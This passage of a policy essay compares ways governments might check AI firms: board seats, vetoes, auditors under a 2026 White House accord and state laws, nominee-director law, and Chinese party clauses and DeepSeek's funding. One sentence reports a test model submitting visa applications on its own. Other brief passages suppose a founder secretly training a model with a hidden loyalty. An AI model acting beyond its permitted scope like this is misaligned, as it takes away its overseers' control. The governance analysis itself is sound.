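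The press can deter officials from threatening a firm only if someone finds out about the threat. Blocking a big merger makes the news, but a private favour may not, and the firm that granted it has its own reasons to keep quiet. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* objects that the deals Trump and Altman have in mind would probably be private bargains, without the transparency and conflict-of-interest rules in Sanders's bill. Those rules would help, but the public fund's published votes would not show a favour that a firm did to avoid a hostile vote.

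Markets also offer some protection. If an official blocks a valuable deal, the share price may fall, and investors will know whom to blame. A public stake adds to the pressure on him, because the government loses money too. If it owned 5 per cent of the firm in the example, it would lose 50 if he blocked the deal. The official would not pay that himself, but Mukunda expects politicians to feel enormous pressure before each election to keep up the value of a stake in OpenAI.

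That pressure would make officials less likely to hurt the firm out of spite, but also less willing to restrain it when they should. Huddleston and DeHaven warn that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that could lower the value of a company the government partly owns. Such a regulator might be slow to stop a founder from gathering power for himself while the share price rose.

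## Two views in between: independent appointees, and seats that change little

Supporters and critics of a state check mostly assume that whoever uses the public's rights in a firm will do what incumbent officials want. Some people in between think a government can create a check and then leave it to independent appointees, much as it appoints judges whom it cannot instruct. Others think both sides overestimate how much seats and vetoes matter.

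### Keeping ministers at a distance

The best-known model for an independent check is Temasek, Singapore's state investment company. A public body under the finance minister owns all of Temasek, which holds stakes in companies such as Singapore Airlines and the bank DBS. Under the constitution, the government cannot appoint or remove a Temasek director or chief executive unless the president agrees. The president is an elected head of state who does not run the government and cannot belong to a party when standing for election. A minister who wanted a favour from the airline would have to go through Temasek's board, and if the board refused, the minister could not replace it without the president's consent.

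Singapore created the president's veto to stop a future government from spending the country's savings, but it has not had the kind of change of government that would test the veto. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959, and the last three elected presidents all previously held office for the party. If a president uses the veto against the advice of his council of advisers, Parliament can overrule him with a two-thirds majority, which the party has always had. Ho Ching ran Temasek from 2004 to 2021, and for nearly all of that time her husband, Lee Hsien Loong, was prime minister. None of this shows that Temasek took political orders.

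The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, gives similar advice in its *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*, last revised in 2024. The guidelines say that governments should set a state company's goals openly and then let its managers run it. They also recommend separating the office that votes the state's shares from the offices that regulate the market. That would address R Street's complaint about Renault, where the French state was both shareholder and regulator. However, the guidelines are not binding, so governments can ignore them. France belongs to the OECD, and the guidelines had recommended this separation for ten years when the minister bought the extra Renault shares.

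A holding company that leaves managers alone also offers little protection against a dangerous founder, because it is unlikely to find out if he is training a model for his own use. To catch him, its directors would need the same access that a minister would want in order to meddle.

### Auditors whom the firm hires

In 2026 the United States tried outside auditors instead of public shareholders. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

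The Accord asks each company for four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
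3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard notes that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single way of testing. The Accord also seems to leave open whether the chief executive or the board committee picks the auditor. A chief executive with something to hide would want a lenient one, so the committee would be the safer choice, but it may not be very independent. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can choose the board members from whom the committee is drawn.

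The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Officials have since become more involved. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days. At its first official meeting, it commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, on topics including "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies and agreed dates. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January.

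Officials therefore have some say over when the companies hire auditors but no formal say over whom they hire, though they could still influence the choice informally. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the task force's leaders include the chief technology officer of the Department of War and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law. The law firm also warns that the companies' promise to meet regularly and agree on standards may raise antitrust concerns. A company worried about antitrust enforcement might avoid an auditor it thought the chairman disliked, even if he never said so. There is no public sign that this has happened.

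Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. A developer counts as large if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

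Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the developer hires the auditor under this law too. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. If the framework doesn't cover hidden loyalties, a founder whose model has one could still pass every audit.

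Other parts of the Illinois law may do more to restrain a founder. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), large developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. The company writes the summaries itself, so a founder with a secret model might try to leave it out. But he would also have to keep employees quiet, and the law protects those who raise safety concerns, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

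California gives officials more influence over who the auditors are, but does not make companies hire them. SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors the agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The agency, whose head is appointed by the governor, will also write the procedures for suspending an auditor or ending its designation. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest and conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an auditor's integrity or competence. A governor's appointee could stretch that last phrase to cover an auditor whose findings were politically awkward.

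A company may pay one of these auditors at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. The law also expressly allows a company to choose an auditor that the agency has not designated, or to have no audit at all. The main incentive to have an audit is that, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider the fact that the company had one that met the standards identified under the law.

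California's governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the registration of AI auditors the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Under the March 2026 version of the bill, auditors would register with a state agency that keeps and shares reports of their misconduct (AGORA, *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*), though the final wording may differ. Registration would not let officials choose a company's auditor, but the misconduct reports could scare clients away from an auditor.

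These state laws could also reinforce each other. Illinois will require audits starting on the day of California's deadline for its criteria. If companies then use California's list to find respectable auditors, an auditor removed from it could lose most of its business, and the agency would have far more power than SB 813 formally gives it. Congress could change this. It is considering the FRONTIER Act, which also provides for independent third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring.

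### Power without a seat

People who think seats change little would say these details hardly matter. Officials already decide who gets licences and contracts, and they can open investigations or issue emergency orders. A board seat would add little to a president's power if he can already get a company to take back its chief executive without owning a share, as Trump may have done at Nvidia.

The legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng made a similar argument about China in *Beyond Ownership* (2015). They found that large companies, both state-owned and private, got subsidies and access to protected markets, stayed close to officials and helped carry out government policy. Of the 100 largest private companies, 95 had a founder or controller who was or had been a member of a party or state body such as a people's congress. Most analysts had assumed that the state controlled state-owned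 companies much more than private ones.

The state also had less control over its own companies than its shares suggested. Managers of the biggest state groups held high political rank themselves, and the agency meant to supervise them often struggled to do so. Milhaupt and Zheng concluded that judging by ownership overstates the state's control over state-owned companies and understates its control over private ones.

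The figure of 95 in 100 is hard to interpret. A founder might join a congress because officials expect it of him, or because membership helps him protect his company from them. Milhaupt and Zheng recognise that companies and the state influence each other, and they think companies' capture of the state explains Chinese state capitalism better than ownership does. Their argument also concerns shares rather than board seats or vetoes, which a state can hold while owning almost nothing, as at Britoil.

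China is also an extreme case, since its courts and press rarely challenge the ruling party, whereas an American company can sue the government and sometimes win. Even so, American officials who hold no seats in AI companies have started giving them instructions. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that in October 2026 the task force told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. Asking companies to fix such faults is ordinary safety work and far from capture, but the same officials could use the same channel to make harmful requests.

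The view that seats change little is weakest where officials lack information. An official can threaten to cancel a contract only over something he knows about, and a founder with a secret model will not tell him. A director who found out could tell him, so a seat could matter a lot even if the director's single vote changed little.

### What each view predicts

Suppose officials improperly ask four AI companies for a list of users who criticise the president. The state has a veto over two of the companies. One of those two gets most of its income from government contracts, and the other sells mainly to the public. The two companies without a state veto are split the same way.

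If the critics are right, the companies under a veto, including the one that sells mainly to the public, should give in more often than the others. If seats and vetoes change little, the two government contractors should give in and the other two should refuse, whatever the state's formal rights. If the people who favour independent appointees are right, a veto should make no difference when the president cannot dismiss the appointee who holds it, because that appointee should not use it to help him.

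Supporters of a state check care more about a different test, in which a founder tries to keep a powerful model for himself. They expect the companies with a public check to find out sooner and stop him more often, and they and the critics could both be right.

| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The state belongs inside the firm | State directors or vetoes stopped insiders when the firm's own board had failed to | Insiders hid their plans from state directors or simply outvoted them |
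| Such checks hand officials control | Firms did more for incumbents once officials had a seat or veto, above all before elections | Firms treated incumbents the same before and after |
| Independent appointees can hold the power | Appointees refused incumbents and kept their posts, and a change of government made little difference | Incumbents replaced the appointees, or went around them, when enough was at stake |
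| Seats change little | Officials got favours just as often from firms where they had no seat, and firms that needed the government most gave in most | A firm gave in more after officials gained a seat, though it needed the government no more than before |

Real cases are harder to interpret because governments choose which companies to take seats in. They may choose companies that already depend on the state, which would make seats look more powerful than they are. A company that gains or loses a state director while little else changes therefore provides better evidence than a comparison between two companies.

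How hard governments try to get seats is also evidence of how much the seats add. If seats added little, we would not expect officials to go to much trouble to get them, though they might still want shares for the money or a seat for the information. But if a government that can already license, investigate and punish a company also insists on a vote or a veto inside it, its officials presumably expect some control that their other powers do not give them.

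## Whom a state-nominated director must serve

Officials who win a seat on a company's board may get less control than they expected. Under English and American law, a director must serve the company, even if a minister chose him and could replace him next year. This means he cannot simply follow the minister's instructions, though he can listen to the minister's views.

Section 173 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to "exercise independent judgment", and section 170 says they owe their duties to the company. According to the Act's official notes, directors may not subordinate their powers to the will of others. But they may keep to an agreement that the company has properly made, even if it limits their later decisions, and they may act in any way that the company's constitution authorises. So if a firm's constitution required the state's director to vote as the minister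 directed, section 173 would not stop him from obeying. He would still have to act in good faith for the company's success, so he could not vote with the aim of ruining it.

The best-known case on nominee directors is *Kuwait Asia Bank EC v National Mutual Life Nominees Ltd* (1990), decided by the Privy Council, the London court that then heard New Zealand's final appeals. Kuwait Asia Bank had appointed two directors to a New Zealand company that later failed, and the trustee for the company's depositors sued both the directors and the bank. The court held that the bank was not responsible for its nominees' negligence. As Stevens (2019) explains, the two directors were supposed to ignore the bank's interests and wishes, so they could not have defended themselves by saying they had followed its instructions. The bank would have been liable only for its own misconduct, such as exploiting its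 position as their employer to gain an improper advantage.

The rule that makes a nominee independent therefore also protects his nominator from liability. A government could put a careless director on the board of an AI firm and normally not be liable to the people he harms.

In Hawkes v Cuddy, which Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2009) quotes, the Court of Appeal held that a nominated director may take his nominator's interests into account if he genuinely thinks his decision is best for the company. He may also owe his nominator separate duties as its employee, as a civil servant on a board would, but these cannot reduce his duties to the company.

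Delaware law matters more for AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies. Its basic rule is similar. According to Weil's *Representing a Portfolio Company*, even a director appointed by a single shareholder under a contract owes duties to the corporation and all its shareholders.

### What the director may tell the government

A government may want a director's information more than his vote, because he is entitled to see almost everything the board sees, including its legal advice. Delaware's courts call this right "essentially unfettered", but they have been less clear about whether he can pass what he learns to the shareholder who chose him.

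Funds controlled by the investor Carl Icahn owned about 1.4 per cent of Illumina, an American gene-sequencing company, and nominated one of his employees, Andrew Teno, whom shareholders elected to the board in 2023. Teno gave Icahn confidential papers, including legal advice, and the funds used them to sue other directors. In *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al*, the judge, Fioravanti (2024), ruled that Teno had no right to share the papers and struck the material from the complaint. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear an early appeal, according to *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024).

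Fioravanti found that earlier decisions let a director share information with a shareholder in two situations. In the first, the shareholder has the right to designate him, by contract or through its voting power. In the second, the director also controls the shareholder or owes it a duty of loyalty as its manager. A person with "only one brain", as the courts put it, cannot hide from himself in one job what he learned in the other. Neither situation applied to Teno, because Icahn's funds had too few votes to control his election and he was only an employee. He had also agreed to a code of conduct that barred him from sharing confidential information. The law is not entirely settled. National Law Review's *Must Designated Business and Corporate Directors Keep Secret* notes that a 2013 ruling in favour of sharing seems to conflict with one from 1993.

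A government would often be in a stronger position than Icahn. If Sanders's public fund held half of an AI firm's votes, or if a government held a golden share with the right to name a director, a director it named could probably tell it what he learned. But the cases Fioravanti reviewed involved investors and companies, and a court might treat a government differently. The cases also bar a shareholder who receives such information from spreading it further. Sanders's fund might therefore have to keep a firm's secrets from the White House, even though the president would appoint the fund's commissioners. It is hard to see who would enforce that if the fund and the president both wanted the information shared.

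A company can withhold legal advice from a director it distrusts in three situations: if it agreed limits in advance, if it openly set up a committee without him, or if he and the company have clearly become opponents. It cannot do so simply by meeting without telling him. In 1995 Northwest Airlines held a meeting about how to defend itself against the Dutch airline KLM, a large shareholder, without telling KLM's directors on the Northwest board. A court later ordered Northwest to hand over the information.

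These rules could help an AI firm keep secrets from a director who would misuse them. But a founder with a loyal majority could also use an open committee to keep a state director away from the project the government most needed to know about.

British law is less encouraging to a nominee who wants to share company information. A director must avoid conflicts of interest, including over the use of that information, according to Russell-Cooke's *Overview of directors duties under the Companies Act 2006* (2009). The other directors can authorise a conflict, as the Chartered Governance Institute's *Directors general duties under the Companies Act 2006* notes. A minister's nominee would therefore be wise to get the board's permission, or rely on a clause in the articles, before passing on board papers.

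German company law makes an exception for public owners in its secrecy rules for supervisory boards, which oversee a stock corporation's managers. Board members must normally be loyal to the company and keep its secrets, as Rose & Partner's *The Supervisory Board of the AG in Germany* explains. Section 394 of the Stock Corporation Act lifts the duty of secrecy for members who owe their seats to a public authority, so that they can report to it. The exception applies only if a law, the company's articles or an agreement disclosed to the supervisory board requires them to report, and it does not cover secrets that are irrelevant to the report.

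Section 395 then requires the officials who receive these reports to protect the company's secrets. In the English text from LawEuro (2021), however, this requirement does not apply to "notifications made in an official capacity", so officials could still pass a secret to some others in government. The German exception lets a minister learn more from his nominee, but it does not relax the nominee's duty of loyalty or entitle the minister to direct the nominee's vote.

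French law is more open about the government's interest. Under a 2014 ordinance on companies with state shareholdings, ministers can appoint a representative of the state to some boards. Directors whom the state proposes to shareholders also represent the state's interests as a shareholder. But the Civil Code requires managers to run a company in the company's own interest, so a state representative who knowingly voted to harm it would have a weak legal defence.

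### Why a threat can work better than an order

Suppose a minister tells his nominee to vote against a merger. The director can do so if he honestly thinks the merger is bad for the company, but he has to vote for it if he thinks it is good. Cripps' *Nominee directors you can nominate but not dominate* warns that a nominee who simply votes as instructed risks a claim for breach of duty. But a court would have to work out what he really believed, which is hard because most big decisions have respectable arguments on both sides, and a director who wants to please a minister can usually find one that supports the minister's position.

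A state-nominated director has even more discretion at a public benefit corporation such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A vote to delay a dangerous model can be consistent with his duty of loyalty there, even if it costs shareholders money. But he could also describe a favour to a minister as serving the public.

If the director cannot separate his two roles, he can leave the room and not vote. That protects the company from a decision made for someone else's benefit, but it also means the government's nominee is absent for the questions that matter most to the government, which would suit a founder with something to hide.

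The people hurt by a disloyal director usually cannot sue him for breaking his duties, because he owes those duties to the company. Normally the rest of the board would have to decide that the company should sue, or shareholders would have to sue on its behalf. If a nominee helped a minister get hold of users' chat records, the users might have a claim under privacy law but probably not under company law. The firm might not want to sue if it needed the minister's approval for its next model.

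The people who give a nominee director orders are sometimes easier to hold liable. In *Central Bank of Ecuador and Others v Conticorp Sa and Others* (2015), the Privy Council found that a nominee director had breached his duties by letting a third party make his decisions. According to CMS's *Lessons for nominee directors and their appointing shareholders*, the company had acted only on the instructions of Conticorp and its associates. The claim was against Conticorp and its associates, for dishonestly assisting the director's breach. A minister who gave a nominee director an improper order in writing might worry about a similar claim.

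He has little reason to give such an order, however, because he can simply tell the director that he is disappointed and mention that the seat is up for renewal soon. A shareholder with the right to appoint a director can often replace him without giving a reason, and a director who changes his vote to keep his seat can say he changed his mind. The Privy Council's warning to employers in the Kuwait case might cover an open threat, but a hint would be very hard to prove.

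A dispute at FairXchange, a trading company, shows how removing a director can settle a disagreement. Ira Weiss, who represented venture capital funds on its three-member board, wanted to look at alternatives to a takeover by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Court Rules Director and Funds He Represented Were Joint Clients* (2023), the other two directors allegedly shut him out of the talks and persuaded friendly shareholders to remove him. The sale then went ahead. Weiss did not give way, but a director who needed the job might have. Rules that restrict dismissal are meant to make directors less likely to yield to such pressure.

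### Government directors at Comsat and the Post Office

The United States has put presidential appointees on a private company's board before. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 set up Comsat, a company with private shareholders that was to run America's part of a worldwide satellite network. The Act, reproduced in JAXA's *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, had the president appoint three directors with the Senate's consent. Communications companies that owned shares elected six more and the other shareholders elected six, according to a White House press release (1975). If the two groups of six disagreed, the president's three could decide the vote.

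Presidents chose people with quite different backgrounds. A list in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library names three of Ford's pending nominees: two Republicans, one of them a former chairman of General Motors, and a Democrat, the union leader George Meany. Reagan's choices included people closer to his own politics. The American Presidency Project's *Nomination of Neal B. Freeman To Be a Member of the Board* describes Freeman as a former Washington editor of National Review, a conservative magazine. The Reagan Library (1987) records the reappointment of Michael McManus, who had worked in Reagan's White House. These backgrounds show that a president could appoint his allies, but they don't show that those allies followed his orders.

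It is harder to find out what these directors did. Safely and Seavey (1984), in *Interview with Jerome Breslow*, asked Comsat's corporate secretary about its board. Breslow thought the company's founding group had been "rather political", but he had more to say about the directors from the communications companies. AT&T, which had three of them, was at once a customer, competitor and owner of Comsat. Joseph Charyk, Comsat's former head, told the COMSAT History Project that those directors stayed out of the detailed discussions when Comsat planned its move into domestic satellites. Everybody could see their commercial conflict, but a president's private request to one of his appointees would have been much harder to spot.

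Not everyone was convinced that Comsat's three presidential directors gave the public a voice in the company. In 1980 a study by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated Comsat, concluded that a government representative should join Comsat's delegations to international satellite bodies to protect the public interest. Quello, one of the commissioners, doubted that this was necessary. A place on a delegation is different from a board seat, but the proposal suggests doubt that the board seats were enough. In 1999 a US Senate committee report called Comsat's special ownership and governance rules "unnecessarily intrusive" and criticized them for holding back competition and limiting the company's access to capital. Comsat shows that a private company can operate for decades with presidential appointees on its board, but it provides little evidence of whether those appointees would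 have resisted improper pressure.

The government's director at Britain's Post Office told ministers too little. The state owns the whole company, and from 2012 an official from the government's shareholder agency, now called UK Government Investments, sat on the board. By then the company had spent years bringing charges of theft and false accounting against people who ran its local branches. It relied on Horizon, an accounting system whose reported shortfalls often did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon evidence, and the Post Office brought most of those cases.

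In 2015 a minister asked the new chairman, Tim Parker, to look into the complaints. Parker had a barrister, Jonathan Swift, review them, and in early 2016 Swift recommended further work. Parker told the public inquiry into the scandal in 2024 that, on legal advice, he had not shared Swift's report with the rest of the board. The government's own director, Richard Callard, therefore did not receive it and could not pass it on. He might have learned more if he had insisted on seeing it. Still, the state missed a crucial document even though it owned every share and had a seat on the board. The founder of an AI firm could hide a secret model from a state-nominated director in the same way.

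### When a minister asks about a dangerous model

Suppose a government owns shares in an AI firm and has a contractual right to name one director. On Monday the director it named reads in the board's papers that an unreleased model can break into the control systems of power stations. The board will decide on Friday whether to release it. On Tuesday a minister who has heard a rumour asks her what the model can do.

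Whether the director can tell the minister depends on where the company is. In Delaware, the contract would probably allow her to tell the body that appointed her, but if the minister runs a different department, he may have no right to know. In Britain, she should get the board's permission unless the company's articles already allow her to share the information. In Germany, she could tell the authority that put her on the board if she had a duty to report to it. She should probably describe the danger without the technical details of the attack, since the authority could understand the risk without them.

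In any of these countries, her safest first step is to ask the chairman to brief the government at once. A responsible chairman would probably agree. If he refuses, she can ask for an earlier board meeting and put her objection in the minutes. Until then, she can tell the minister to ask the company himself, though this would also give him a strong hint.

If the chairman is a founder who wants to keep a dangerous model for himself, it is risky for a state-nominated director to ask his permission to tell the government, because the request warns him. She might instead go straight to the minister and hope that whistleblower laws, or a court's sympathy for someone who prevented a disaster, would protect her. But the board could then treat her as an opponent, withhold its legal advice from her and set up a committee without her. The government would learn about this model but might never hear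 about later ones.

Suppose the chairman agrees to the briefing, and the minister asks the director to vote for a delay. She can take his view into account, and she has good reasons of her own to agree, since an attack on a power station could ruin the company as well as hurt the public. On Thursday the minister calls again. He wants the company to give his office a private copy of the model while it stays off the market, and he mentions that her term ends in March. She should refuse to help him get the copy and, unless a secrecy order forbids it, tell the board about the call. But on Friday she will probably still vote for the delay, and the board won't be able to tell whether she did it to protect the public or to keep her seat.

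## Party organisations and special management shares in Chinese firms

The Chinese Communist Party works inside companies through party organisations, which own no shares. The party's constitution requires members to carry out its decisions, so a member on a Chinese company's board cannot tell the party that the law does not let him take orders, as a director in London or Delaware could tell a minister. Separately, state bodies have bought tiny stakes with special rights, known as special management shares, in the Chinese units of some internet companies.

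### What a party organisation does

Article 18 of China's Company Law, as revised in 2023, requires companies to provide the necessary conditions for Chinese Communist Party organisations to carry out their activities. The party's constitution calls for an organisation in any workplace with at least three full party members, which covers most sizeable companies.

In a small private company, the party organisation may be a cell of a few employees who hold study sessions, collect dues and recruit new members. The party constitution gives the cell the job of guiding the company to follow the law and party policy, but no right to make business decisions. The party committee in a state-owned company is much more powerful, and under the constitution it discusses and decides major issues. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) explains that these committees had long handled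 appointments, promotions and discipline. All senior executives were party members, and many also held a party post.

Company charters contained little about the party's role until 2015, when the party and the government told state-owned companies to include it. The state was bringing more private investors into these companies and did not want to lose control. In 2017 the agency that oversees state-owned companies circulated ten model clauses. The table shows Lin and Milhaupt's count of how many of the listed companies that amended their charters by the end of 2018 adopted each clause.

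| Model clause | Kind | State-owned adopters | Private adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the party's constitution | Symbolic | 99% | 97% |
| Set up a party committee | Symbolic | 100% | 99% |
| Pay for party activities | Symbolic | 90% | 80% |
| Board consults the party committee before major decisions | Decisions | 74% | 37% |
| Management consults the party committee before major decisions | Decisions | 41% | 14% |
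| Party can nominate directors and managers | Personnel | 66% | 23% |
| Set up a party discipline committee | Personnel | 76% | 22% |
| Top executives also sit on the party committee | Personnel | 58% | 26% |
| Chairman is also party secretary | Personnel | 34% | 5% |
| Full-time deputy party secretary | Personnel | 27% | 3% |

The symbolic clauses mostly put existing practice into writing, but the clauses on decisions could matter far more. Lin and Milhaupt consider that the strongest clauses in effect give the party decision-making rights senior to the board's, although a board that has to consult the party committee can formally still ignore its advice. The personnel clauses make disagreement less likely, because directors whom the committee nominated have a reason to listen to it.

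### Which companies adopted the clauses

Lin and Milhaupt searched the 2015 to 2018 filings of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. State-owned companies had to adopt the clauses, but about 10 per cent still had none by the end of 2018, and very few of these were already consulting a party committee without one. Nearly 6 per cent of private companies adopted clauses, although they had no duty to and Lin and Milhaupt found no public statement suggesting that they should.

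State-owned companies were less likely to adopt the clauses if they had other large shareholders, or if several layers of companies separated them from the state. Those also listed in Hong Kong or abroad were just as likely to adopt some clauses, but adopted about 1.2 fewer of the ten on average. Private investors and foreign markets therefore seem to have limited the party's formal role even in companies the state controlled.

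Private companies were more likely to adopt clauses if they had political connections, meaning a director or chief executive who had once held a government or party post of middle rank or higher. Of the private companies that adopted clauses, 64 per cent had such a connection, compared with 47 per cent of those that did not. After allowing for differences such as size, finances and location, a connection raised the probability of adoption by almost 3 percentage points, a large increase given that the average was below 6 per cent.

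Political connections had less to do with which clauses a private company chose. Connected adopters were slightly more likely to give the party a say in decisions, but this result disappeared when Lin and Milhaupt measured connections by the share of connected directors. They interpreted most private companies' adoptions as signals of loyalty that gave the party little real power.

This looks like anticipatory compliance. But an official may have asked in private, or companies may have hired former officials and adopted clauses for the same reason, such as a need for permits. Most private companies in the study did not adopt the clauses, and only about 2 per cent of all private companies made their boards consult the party committee. In information technology, 16 per cent of state-owned and private companies combined adopted clauses, one of the lowest rates of any industry.

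The figures stop at 2018, before the current AI companies mattered much. In December 2019 the party's Central Committee and the government for the first time called on private companies to set up party committees. After that, a private company's decision to adopt clauses can hardly be called unprompted.

Shareholders had to approve these amendments by a two-thirds majority, which gave them a rare chance to vote on the party's role. Lin found in *Institutionalizing Political Influence in Business* that minority shareholders approved the amendments at a rate of 77 per cent and foreign shareholders at 53 per cent, both far below the overall rate. The amendments nearly always passed. One exception was at Tianjin Real Estate Development, where the vote failed in January 2017. The agency in charge of state companies then suspended votes wherever the state held less than two-thirds of the shares.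 When the Tianjin company tried again in May, its shareholders approved the amendment almost unanimously.

Managers resisted too, in Lin's account. About 14 per cent of adopting companies amended their party clauses more than once, and the disputes were mainly over who could choose the company's staff. The companies Lin counts as resisting ended up with far fewer clauses than the others, which suggests that their repeat amendments were not just the result of the party demanding more.

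The resisting companies tended to be large, nationally important ones whose managers had political influence. They were also less profitable, and Lin suspects that some insiders were taking money out of them. One purpose of the reform was to stop managers from running state companies for their own benefit. This matters for AI firms because the strongest insiders seem to have been best able to keep the party out, even though a check on them may have been most useful. The clauses alone don't show that any business decision changed, so other researchers have looked at companies' performance and share prices.

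### A 1 per cent stake and a seat on the board

In April 2021, ByteDance sold 1 per cent of its main Chinese subsidiary, which holds licences for the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao. The buyer was owned by three state bodies, including a fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The buyer received one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board and appointed Wu Shugang, an official with a background at the regulator. According to press reports, the state's rights include a say over content on ByteDance's Chinese platforms and over strategy, investments and senior appointments.

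TikTok, which ByteDance built, told American senators in 2022 that ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary had needed the state shareholder to get a news licence. If so, officials used their power over licences to obtain a board seat. TikTok also said that the stake did not affect its business outside China, which belongs to a different part of the group.

Weibo, a social network similar to X, had made a similar deal in 2020. A company owned by the same state fund bought 1 per cent of Weibo's main Chinese unit and could name one of its three directors. Weibo has told investors that this shareholder can also veto certain decisions about content and some future fundraising, which gives it considerably more power than one vote in three. In January 2023 the fund took 1 per cent of an Alibaba unit in Guangzhou and named a director there. A state media group had bought a similar stake in a unit of Youku,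 Alibaba's video site, a few months earlier.

A director's vote or veto affects only what the board decides. A board may meet a few times a year, while moderators remove posts all day. Engineers decide which videos an algorithm promotes, normally without asking directors about each change. These boards also oversee subsidiaries rather than the whole group, so a founder could move a sensitive project to another company in the group.

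This objection is weaker if the company's articles require the board to discuss content or let the state's director choose the head of moderation. The director can also phone that person without waiting for a board meeting. It is hard to tell how often these directors have done so, because the subsidiaries do not publish their board minutes.

Officials could change what ByteDance published before they had a board seat. In April 2018, three years before the sale, regulators made it shut down Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000 and to strengthen the party's work inside the company. The 1 per cent stake may still have given officials earlier warning and an easier way to make requests.

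### DeepSeek's founder keeps the votes

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that became famous in January 2025 for its cheap and capable models, had no outside investors until June 2026. When it raised about 51 billion yuan (roughly $7.4 billion) that month, reports spread that a state fund was the only outside investor with a say in running the company. The fund does seem to have been the only one with voting rights, but its stake was very small.

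*DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that every investor in DeepSeek's second funding round except the National AI Industry Investment Fund had to invest through a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and got no votes. Tencent accepted these terms although it invested about 10 billion yuan. According to ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, which draws on earlier press reports, the state fund invested directly, received voting rights and could sell at any time. The other investors had to keep their stakes for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner.

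The newsletter goes further and says that Beijing got the only outside "seat", but the reports it cites do not establish that the fund got a board seat. They say that the fund got votes and that private investors got no board seats.

The fund invested only about 1 billion yuan, which would buy about a quarter of 1 per cent of the company at the valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion given by ciw.news. Liang controlled roughly 84 per cent, so the fund could not block anything in an ordinary shareholder vote, and Liang alone had more than the two-thirds needed to change the charter. The fund would have real power inside DeepSeek only if it had a special right, such as a veto, and there is no public evidence of one. The headline of Jiang (2026), *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, also describes the round as strengthening the founder.

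A second round, reported in October, brought in much more state money. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese finance site's summary of a report in The Information, puts the total at 105.5 billion yuan. State investors supplied about 27 per cent of it, up from 2 per cent in June. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, while the national AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan. At the new valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, the state investors' money would buy about 4.6 per cent of DeepSeek.

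Hardly any of this money came with voting rights. The new investors joined a partnership that owns 17.3 per cent of the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). A firm 99 per cent owned by Liang manages the partnership, although it holds only 0.0001 per cent of the partnership's capital. The arrangement is similar to a golden share, except that the founder holds it instead of the state.

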